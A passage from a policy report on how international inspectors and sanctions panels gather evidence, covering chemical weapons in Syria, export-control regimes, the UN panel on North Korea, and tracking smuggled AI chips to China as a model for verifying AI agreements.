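Since March 2025, OPCW teams have worked in Syria with the new government's cooperation. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 of these and taken 19 samples. Barrels buried at one site contained two chemical warfare agents. In May, a team found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at sites in the north and centre of the country.

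The weapons fit the earlier findings well. That June, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs matched those from the Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun attacks. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026) reports that the teams also recovered ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine. Russia's delegate told the Council that OPCW supporters should "cool their ardour" until someone had verified the finds impartially. The finds provide much less evidence about Douma, where the weapon was chlorine.

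How much did Syria leave out? The OPCW thinks that at least four of the locations it had visited by May 2026 should perhaps have been in the declaration. If the same share held for all 100, the total would be about

100 × 4/20 = 20

undeclared sites, nearly as many as the 26 on the list. This is only a rough guess. Inspectors presumably started with the most suspicious places, which would make it too high, but they had not finished analysing what they found, which could make it too low.

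The full extent of Syria's chemical weapons program may never be known. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before the OPCW could account for them, and Israel bombed several weapons sites after the government fell. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a completely accurate declaration is possible.

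Iraq shows that gaps in a declaration are not always evidence of hidden weapons. UN inspectors there in the 1990s had military pressure behind them and far stronger powers than inspectors had in Syria, yet *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* (2021) points out that they could never guarantee that Iraq had disarmed. After the 2003 invasion, American searchers found some old, abandoned chemical munitions but no active stockpile. Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of it. Inspectors were right that the paperwork was unreliable in both countries, but only Syria's gaps concealed a working arsenal. Missing training logs could likewise mean that an AI developer is hiding a training run or that it is just bad at keeping logs.

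The clean-up is under way but short of money. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In October, Koblentz warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. In November, Deutsch reported, the OPCW's new head told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and the work in Syria might have to stop.

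### When the victim invites the inspectors

A state that believes it is the victim of a chemical attack can ask the OPCW for a technical assistance visit. The inspectors don't need permission from the suspected attacker, and the host has good reason to help them. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed, and the British government asked the OPCW to check this finding.

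An OPCW team visited in March, took blood from the victims and collected samples in the city. Designated laboratories analysed them without relying on the British results. On 12 April, 39 days after the poisoning, the OPCW confirmed that Britain had identified the chemical correctly and added that it was very pure. In the Douma case, the Fact-Finding Mission took almost 11 months to report, and attribution took nearly five years.

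The visit was fast partly because it answered a narrow question. The OPCW did not say who had made or used the poison, and it named the chemical only in a confidential report to governments. British police investigated who was responsible, using camera footage and travel records, and in September prosecutors charged two Russians, whom the government identified as military intelligence officers. SIPRI's *Strengthening global regimes* (2020) notes that targeted poisonings call for a criminal investigation as well as a chemical analysis. Russia denied involvement and proposed a joint investigation with Britain, but the Executive Council rejected the proposal by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. Members later added Novichok agents to the convention's schedules.

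Other states have since used the same procedure. Germany asked for help after the poisoning of Alexei Navalny in 2020, and Ukraine has done so over riot-control agents at the front. Russia makes its own accusations against Ukraine and expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027, according to Fenin (2026), in *Следствие везли*. Commitment C could include a similar arrangement fairly easily. A government whose hospitals or power grid had suffered an AI-assisted attack could invite an international team to examine the affected computers. The team might confirm how the attack worked, but tracing it to a particular developer or state would usually require evidence from outside that country.

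### Votes and vetoes

Work to attribute chemical attacks in Syria continued because its supporters could move it from a body with a veto to the OPCW Conference, which has none. If the Conference cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, it decides by two thirds of the votes cast. The OPCW Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members, so an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against.

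| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2017 | UN Security Council | Extend the Joint Investigative Mechanism | 12 | 2 | 9 votes and no veto | Failed |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW Conference | Let OPCW staff identify perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 71 | Passed |
| 9 July 2020 | OPCW Executive Council | Give Syria 90 days to comply | 29 | 3 | 28 | Passed |
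| 21 April 2021 | OPCW Conference | Suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 68 | Passed |

The proposal that failed had the support of 80 percent of the Security Council. The one that replaced it passed with 77 percent of the votes cast at the OPCW. Russia opposed both, but only in the first case did its opposition decide the matter. (It used its veto again in 2024 to end the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.)

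For the OPCW's first 20 years, its members almost always decided by consensus, according to Al-Bab (2019), a website on Middle Eastern politics. The dispute over Syria ended that habit and led to majority voting. By majority vote, the OPCW could name the Syrian air force as responsible for attacks and take away Syria's vote, but it could not force Syria to open its bunkers. The hidden weapons came to light only after a change of government.

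Members could also be pragmatic once circumstances changed. The 2021 decision tied the return of Syria's rights to the measures in the 90-day demand, and by May 2026 Syria had still completed none of them. By then, the Conference had authorised the Council to restore the rights in view of any progress made. The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 sponsoring states, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* (2026).

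An AI agreement between only the United States and China could not work this way, because with two members each can block the other. A wider agreement could, though both countries might demand a veto as a condition of joining. Which decisions the veto covered would then matter a great deal. The 2018 vote gave OPCW investigators standing authority, so they did not need another vote to publish each later finding. Under a similar rule, a large power that broke an AI commitment could block penalties but could not stop the monitor from publicly reporting the violation.

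## How export-control regimes and sanctions panels gather evidence

Iraq made the chemical weapons it used against Iran in the 1980s partly from ingredients and equipment that Western companies had sold it. The exporting countries had no common rules for these goods, so a buyer turned away by one country could try another. In 1985 Australia brought supplier countries together to coordinate their controls. The resulting Australia Group is one of four similar export-control regimes, all of which leave the checking to national governments. The UN Security Council went further for North Korea, with a panel of experts who investigated illegal trade themselves for 15 years, until Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in 2024.

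### Shared lists and national decisions

| Regime | Started | Members | Goods covered | China a member? | Russia a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 states | Nuclear material and equipment, and other goods useful for making nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 states and the EU | Chemicals, organisms and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons | No | No |
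| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 states | Missiles, drones and their components | No | Yes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 states | Conventional arms, and civilian goods with military uses | No | Yes |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a typical export-control regime, is a voluntary association, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Technical experts discuss which items to add to its lists and which to drop because they have become too widely available to control. The members then adopt changes by consensus at a yearly meeting and write them into their own laws, as VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) explains. The same consensus rule has caused deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

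The main evidence members share is notices of refused sales. Suppose Germany refuses to sell a vacuum pump because it suspects the buyer is a front for a weapons programme. Germany notifies the other members, and none of them should approve the same sale without first consulting Germany, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *How do NSG participants exchange information?*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy. The Australia Group and the missile regime have similar rules. Wassenaar's rule is weaker, because a member may approve a sale that another has refused and need only tell the others within 60 days of the approval.

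Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also hold an information exchange meeting, where they discuss attempts to evade the controls. Outsiders can't easily judge how candid these discussions are. Russia and China both belong to the group, and a government that suspects either of helping a buyer will probably not describe its intelligence in front of them.

Refusal notices record failed attempts to buy, and members usually learn much less about the sales that went ahead. The Zangger Committee, an older group of nuclear suppliers, is a partial exception. It agreed in 1974 to exchange information about actual exports and licences, but only for countries without nuclear weapons that were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). None of the four regimes publishes its refusal notices, so outsiders can't work out how many suspicious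 orders the system stops or how many of the refused buyers find another seller.

### From order to end-use check

A pressure transducer turns the pressure of a gas into an electrical signal. Computer chip factories and plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges both use large numbers of them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore includes the precise, corrosion-resistant kind on its export-control list.

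Suppose a company in Massachusetts receives an order for fifty of them from a firm in Shanghai. The company finds the item on the US control list, which incorporates the group's list, and applies to the Commerce Department for a licence. The application names the buyer, the final user and the intended use. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments can compare the names with intelligence files and with refusal notices from other members. If they have doubts, they can send an American official to visit the buyer before deciding.

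If US licensing officials refuse an export, the United States notifies the other members of the export-control regime. If they approve it, the licence may forbid resale or restrict the devices to one address. The exporter files a record of the shipment, and customs officers can stop it at the port. After delivery, an American official posted in the region may carry out an end-use check and compare the devices' serial numbers with the paperwork. In China, the Commerce Ministry must agree to the visit and sends officials along. In recent years the United States has carried out well over a thousand checks a year worldwide, compared with tens of thousands of licence applications, so most licensed goods never get an end-use check.

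No international inspector takes part at any step. The Nuclear Suppliers Group contributes a list entry and perhaps an earlier refusal notice. An IAEA inspector would find the transducers only if they were in a nuclear plant that the IAEA visits.

A dishonest buyer can get through this process with false paperwork. From 2009 a Chinese businessman, Sihai Cheng, sent more than a thousand American pressure transducers to Iran, which needed them for its centrifuges. Employees of the manufacturer's Shanghai subsidiary had obtained US licences by lying about who would receive the devices. A visit to the supposed users might have revealed that the devices were missing, but officials reading the applications had little reason to suspect fraud. American investigators eventually uncovered the scheme, and in 2016 a US court sentenced Cheng to nine years in prison.

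### Reports under the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, covers conventional weapons and, unlike the four regimes, is legally binding. Its 118 parties must file an initial report on their control systems and then, by 31 May each year, a report on the previous year's arms exports and imports. The treaty has no inspectors, and the United States and Russia are not parties.

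The treaty's secretariat published its latest figures on 27 August 2026. According to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), 70 of the 115 parties that owed an annual report for 2025 had submitted one, a rate of 61 percent. The presentation also gives a rate of 85 percent for initial reports, but its own counts, 94 submitted out of 116 due, give 81 percent.

Over all eleven years, parties have submitted 794 of the 1,079 reports due, or 74 percent. The annual rate fell from 87 percent for 2015 to 61 percent for 2025, but at least part of the drop is because late reports for recent years are still arriving. The rate for 2023 was 57 percent when the secretariat first presented it and has since risen to 72 percent. First counts have stayed between 54 and 64 percent since the treaty's second year, and the 61 percent for 2025 is the fourth highest of the ten on record. Final rates have probably fallen,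 but by less than the current figures suggest.

Many of the reports are secret. A party can restrict its report to other governments in the treaty, and 30 percent of the reports for 2025 are not public. This leaves about 49 public reports from 115 parties:

70 × 0.70 ÷ 115 ≈ 43 percent

Only 8 percent of reports for 2015 were secret. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington research institute, found that 15 parties had only ever filed secret reports and that another 17 had switched between secret and public reporting with no clear pattern. When reports are secret, researchers can't check exporters' accounts against importers', as OPCW staff do for chemicals. Only other governments can make the comparison, and they may not want to embarrass a customer.

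### The UN panel on North Korea

The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. By 2017 it had adopted ten resolutions, whose measures included bans on North Korea's arms trade and coal exports. The UN Security Council 1718 Committee (2024), which oversees the measures and includes all 15 Council members, called them the UN's most comprehensive sanctions.

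In 2009 the UN Security Council created a Panel of Experts to collect evidence on how states were applying its sanctions on North Korea, report violations and recommend action. In its later years the Panel had eight members, including one from each of the five permanent members of the Council. They could ask any government or company for information, but they could not compel an answer, and North Korea did not let them in. They produced twenty reports in fifteen years, according to Crisis Group, and the last ran to 615 pages.

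Much of the evidence concerned ships. International rules require large ships to broadcast their identity and position by radio. Smugglers switch off the signal or broadcast another ship's identity, so the experts looked for gaps in the broadcasts and checked them against satellite images and port records. The *Wise Honest*, a North Korean cargo ship, stopped broadcasting in August 2017. Satellite images from March 2018 showed it loading coal at the port of Nampo, and a few weeks later Indonesia detained it with coal on board.

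The experts also examined weapons and parts that governments had recovered. In April 2024 three of them went to Ukraine to inspect the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv that January, and identified it as a North Korean Hwasong-11. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, had independently concluded that the missile was North Korean, based on details such as the vanes that steered the rocket's exhaust, the pattern of bolts around the igniter and Korean lettering on some components. *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) covers both investigations. It is the first report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which took over the Panel's work.

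Governments supplied many of the leads. They removed details that might expose their sources, and the experts then looked for independent confirmation. The Panel's investigations widened over time. In 38 North's *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* (2024), a former member describes starting to investigate cyberattacks in 2014, well before stolen cryptocurrency became a major source of income for North Korea. The mandate covered sanctions evasion in general, so the Panel did not need a new resolution to investigate online sources of income.

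### Disputed findings

Before naming a person, company or state, the Panel offered them a chance to reply. This was fair but rarely produced useful information. The Panel's coordinator until April 2023 recalls in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) that, in two years, neither the evaders nor the states helping them gave a constructive answer. Russia complained that the Panel relied on Western information. The coordinator agrees that it did, but says the experts corroborated that information and repeatedly asked Russia and China for theirs, which neither provided.

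Some disputes were about quantities. The Council capped North Korea's imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year, but tankers were secretly delivering more. Satellite images could show a tanker in port but not how much oil it carried. The Panel therefore published separate totals for tankers that were a third, half and 90 percent full, so that readers could see how much the conclusion depended on the assumed load.

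Disputes among the experts themselves were harder to resolve, because the Panel could not publish anything unless all of them agreed. According to the coordinator, the Russian and Chinese experts used this rule to block individual investigations and weaken the analysis. Other governments noticed this and became less willing to share intelligence that the Panel might not be able to use. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the experts to alter a finished report that described Russian violations. Even under this rule, the Panel's last report included about 30 paragraphs on arms transfers between North Korea and Russia.

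The committee that received the reports also worked by consensus, and the coordinator says that since 2017 it had taken no concrete action on any recommendation about enforcing the sanctions. Banks and insurers, however, used the names of ships, companies and account holders in the reports to cut off customers, which probably did more to enforce the sanctions in those years than the committee did.

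### The veto and the replacement

On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed a resolution to extend the Panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted for the resolution and China abstained. The United States said it would find another way to investigate (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). The mandate expired on 30 April, a few weeks after the experts had examined the missile in Ukraine. In its first report, the MSMT argues that Russia wanted to prevent scrutiny of its own arms purchases, and the timing is consistent with that. Russia said that the Panel was biased and that the Council should put an end date on the sanctions.

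The sanctions are still in force because they have no expiry date, and lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The Panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, so Russia could end it alone by vetoing the renewal. An AI monitor would be much safer with a permanent mandate, because a veto could then block an attempt to end it.

Something similar has since happened to the monitoring of sanctions on Iran. The UN reimposed those sanctions in 2025, along with the mandate for a panel of experts. But the Council has to appoint the experts by consensus, and it never appointed any. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the mandate, although 11 members voted for it (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

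In October 2024, 11 countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN to continue the Panel's work on North Korea. Its members are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. The team has published three reports, each on one subject: arms transfers with Russia in May 2025, cyber operations and IT workers in October 2025, and labourers abroad in September 2026. It publishes about as often as the Panel did, but each report is much narrower.

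The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) has the advantage that no Russian or Chinese expert can block its findings. Governments may also be willing to share more intelligence because they are sharing it among allies. The MSMT's first report includes satellite images, shipping routes and a count of 49 ammunition shipments in 2024. It attributes much of this evidence only to "an MSMT participating state".

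When the Panel ended, the world lost a group of experts who tested the tips they received from governments. MSMT consists of the governments that supply the tips, and readers often have no way to check its numbers. For example, it printed two estimates of ammunition shipments from North Korea without reconciling them. One unnamed state estimated that Russian ships carried as many as 9 million rounds in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group that uses public information, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025, a period almost twice as long. The Centre counted fewer types of ammunition, which may explain part of the gap.

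The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), is more open about uncertainty. It estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working abroad, with the upper figure nearly three times the lower. The team notified 35 countries before publication and included replies that contained new, substantive information, much as the Panel did with its right of reply.

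MSMT has less standing than the Panel had. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), some Council members seem to think it lacks the authority of a body the Council created. The forecast suggests admitting more members and explaining how the team works. North Korea called MSMT a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). North Korea would have rejected the findings anyway, so the doubts of other governments matter more. MSMT says 15,000 to 30,000 of the labourers work in Russia, which can also dismiss the report as its opponents' propaganda more easily than one that a Russian expert had signed.

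MSMT's member states and their allies have acted on the same concerns. In October 2026 its members and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and workers abroad, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). It is less clear that others have changed their behavior. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) describes a Seoul human rights group's finding that North Korea's banned coal exports had rebounded in the absence of UN monitoring. The end of the Panel may have contributed, but North Korea smuggled coal while the Panel existed, and closer relations with Russia would have helped the trade anyway.

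### Where an item went and what it is for

Investigators can often establish where an item came from and where it ended up, even when everyone involved is lying. One North Korean missile that Conflict Armament Research examined in Ukraine in August 2024 had parts stamped "113", which probably stands for 2024 in the North Korean calendar. If so, the missile was made, shipped to Russia and fired within about eight months. Either way, the wreckage clearly showed that a prohibited transfer had taken place and that the missile had been used.

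Most goods on the control lists are harder to judge because they have ordinary uses. An official who finds all fifty pressure transducers in a Shanghai chip factory has good evidence that none had been sent to Iran by that day. If some are missing, the official knows that the user broke the licence terms but not whether the devices are measuring gas in a centrifuge or sitting in another company's warehouse. Even if a transducer is still in the factory, it may be used for an unauthorised project.

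Like the transducers, AI chips have more than one use, since the same chip can train a model or help plan a military strike. Knowing where the chips are would still help a monitor check commitment A, but it would be of very little help in checking whether a developer had acted on its test results under commitment B or an army had kept a promise under commitment D.

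## Tracking AI chips under export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, using the same licences, customs records and end-use checks that it applies to pressure transducers. Several hundred thousand of these chips have probably reached China illegally, even though AI chips should be easier to track than transducers. Nvidia designs most of them, one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and training a large model takes thousands in one place.

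### The rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and has changed course several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence required to export the most advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | More chips covered; licence also required for Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| January 2025 | "AI Diffusion Rule", a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced |
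| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China; restriction lifted in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales to China of the H200 and weaker chips |
| November 2026 | Licence required for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries; Diffusion Rule formally repealed |

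China can buy some advanced chips legally. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to sell H200s to China case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them. The exporter must certify that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to American customers. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory tests a sample to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list any remote users in China or seven other places. After the chips leave the United States, the system depends largely on what the buyer reports.

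The newest rule covers rented computing as well as chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, though American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

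The law firm summary Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

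At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 760 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading one job across them.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate: by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

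Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, for a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, arriving at 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by a range of yearly sales per dealer and added an allowance for buyers who did not use a dealer, arriving at 700,000. The final estimate combines the two results.

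The weakest input to Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Chip smuggling may not resemble either crime, and nobody has better data.

Two other estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, many of them older and weaker than the H100. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended that work to 2025.

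| Estimate | Period | Central figure, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The overlap between these ranges is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese dealers from CNAS.

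Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A sixfold gap is hard to explain by paperwork alone, although records often disagree even when traders report honestly, as the OPCW has found with chemicals, and goods that travel through a third port can be recorded under different countries. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify likely purchases of restricted Nvidia chips by universities and research institutes. Such buyers have little reason to hide these purchases within China, where selling the chips is legal.

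The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has since given a higher figure. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the firm estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If an H100 and its share of the server use about 1.4 kilowatts, that equals roughly 1.1 million H100s, in the upper part of Epoch AI's range.

### Prosecutions and missing chips

The largest criminal case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. By April 2026 US prosecutors had indicted several of its employees, whom they accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment gives specifics for only $510 million worth, which prosecutors say reached China in April and May 2025. In a smaller case, the Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty in 2025, and Epoch AI concludes from the plea deal that 1,776 of its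 H100s reached China. Prosecutors in California and Florida brought further cases that year, and Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers shipped through the country. Most of the allegations remain unproven. Prosecutors generally allege that the accused used intermediary companies and made false statements about the final user, much as Sihai Cheng's suppliers did with pressure transducers.

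A comparison of purchases with an inventory brought the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, to light. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. They may be in a warehouse, and Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. A year later, House Democrats were seeking records on whether US officials had mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

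The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list, or 89 percent, so the estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on two unproven cases. If smuggling is this concentrated, a monitor with few inspectors could cover most of it by starting with the largest buyers. Small shipments are presumably harder to detect, however, so smuggling is probably less concentrated than it appears.

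In the mid-2020s the US Commerce Department had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one of them covered both Southeast Asia and Australia. The end-use checks described earlier, well over a thousand a year, have to cover every kind of controlled good, from machine tools to aircraft parts. But chips in a data centre can be inspected efficiently. One visit to a site with 50,000 chips would cover more chips than all the smaller cases on Epoch AI's list combined.

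An on-site visit shows only where the chips are that day. One $120 million order on the list was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still counts its 2,400 chips as smuggled.

### Measuring distance by delay

A location check could show where a chip is without anyone visiting it. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back, which shows that the right chip replied. The server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light,

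maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so each millisecond of a signal's round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 150 km. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which brings the limit closer to 100 km. A cautious monitor would use the larger figure, because signals on some radio links travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

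If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km. That rules out mainland China and Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. A chip in southern Malaysia with a good connection would easily pass this test. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites a former engineer, Tim Fist, who expects the method to show which country a chip is in. For chips close to a border, it would need a server nearby.

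Congestion and slow equipment can only lengthen the delay, so a fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, as long as nobody has extracted its key. A slow reply proves very little, because a chip that takes 60 milliseconds to reply could be in Shanghai or in Malaysia behind a poor connection. A chip that sends no reply may be broken, disconnected for security or stolen, so the monitor would still need inspectors to follow up.

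Alphabet already uses similar technology to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to two Reuters sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software for its customers. An optional check is useful to a company worried about theft but will not expose a smuggler, who can leave the software off.

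### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 eight members of the US House of Representatives from both parties introduced a bill to require location verification for exported AI chips (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). A House committee passed a version in March 2026. By November Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

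The committee's version of the bill is less strict than the debate around it suggests. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a clause that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Timed signals are one option, but on-site audits or statements from the company could also satisfy the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips back before the auditors arrived. The objection is sound, and a company's own statement would be even weaker evidence. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that the draft bill leaves out consumer hardware and does not mandate a remote "kill switch".

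The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the compulsory tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill and a former chip designer, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that prototypes already run on H100s, and complains that trade associations want proof at global scale before anyone deploys the technology. The industry is right that a prototype doesn't show how millions of chips would behave in customers' networks, but this is a better reason to phase the checks in than to reject them.

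China objects to the whole approach. In July 2026 Beijing condemned this bill and two other chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year earlier, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a means of tracking it or shutting it off. Nvidia denied that it did. Even a company with nothing to hide has reason to worry, since a channel between a Chinese data centre and servers under American control might carry more than the chip's location.

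### What chip tracking misses

A perfect location check would have cleared most of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the chips are at their licensed locations, in Malaysia or elsewhere. Customers use them remotely from places such as Beijing. In October 2026 ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put the foreign computing power that China rents at about 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is higher than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025.

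That forecast predates the November rule, which seems to be having an effect. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since then, according to AIAIAI.FYI. To enforce the rule, officials need to know who is behind each customer account, including the owners of any company that rents on another's behalf. This evidence comes from the data centre's business records, which are much easier to falsify than measurements that rely on the speed of light.

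American controls also give no direct view of the chips that China makes for itself. That output is still small. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Outsiders can partly make up for the lack of sales records by observing data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, and puts its capacity at about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

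Seven percent is still a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on its cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei. If each performs like a chip in the earlier example and all of them work on one model, the site would need

10^25 ÷ (81,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 309,000 seconds

or less than four days, to reach 10^25 operations. A country can be far behind in total computing power and still be able to break commitment A every week.

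Chinese developers can also use less computing power by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of distilling their models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the technique has helped, because most of the evidence is in the query logs of the company that owns the stronger model. A monitor that counts chips would see only a modest training run and would probably underestimate the resulting model's capabilities.

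### A register that both sides had joined

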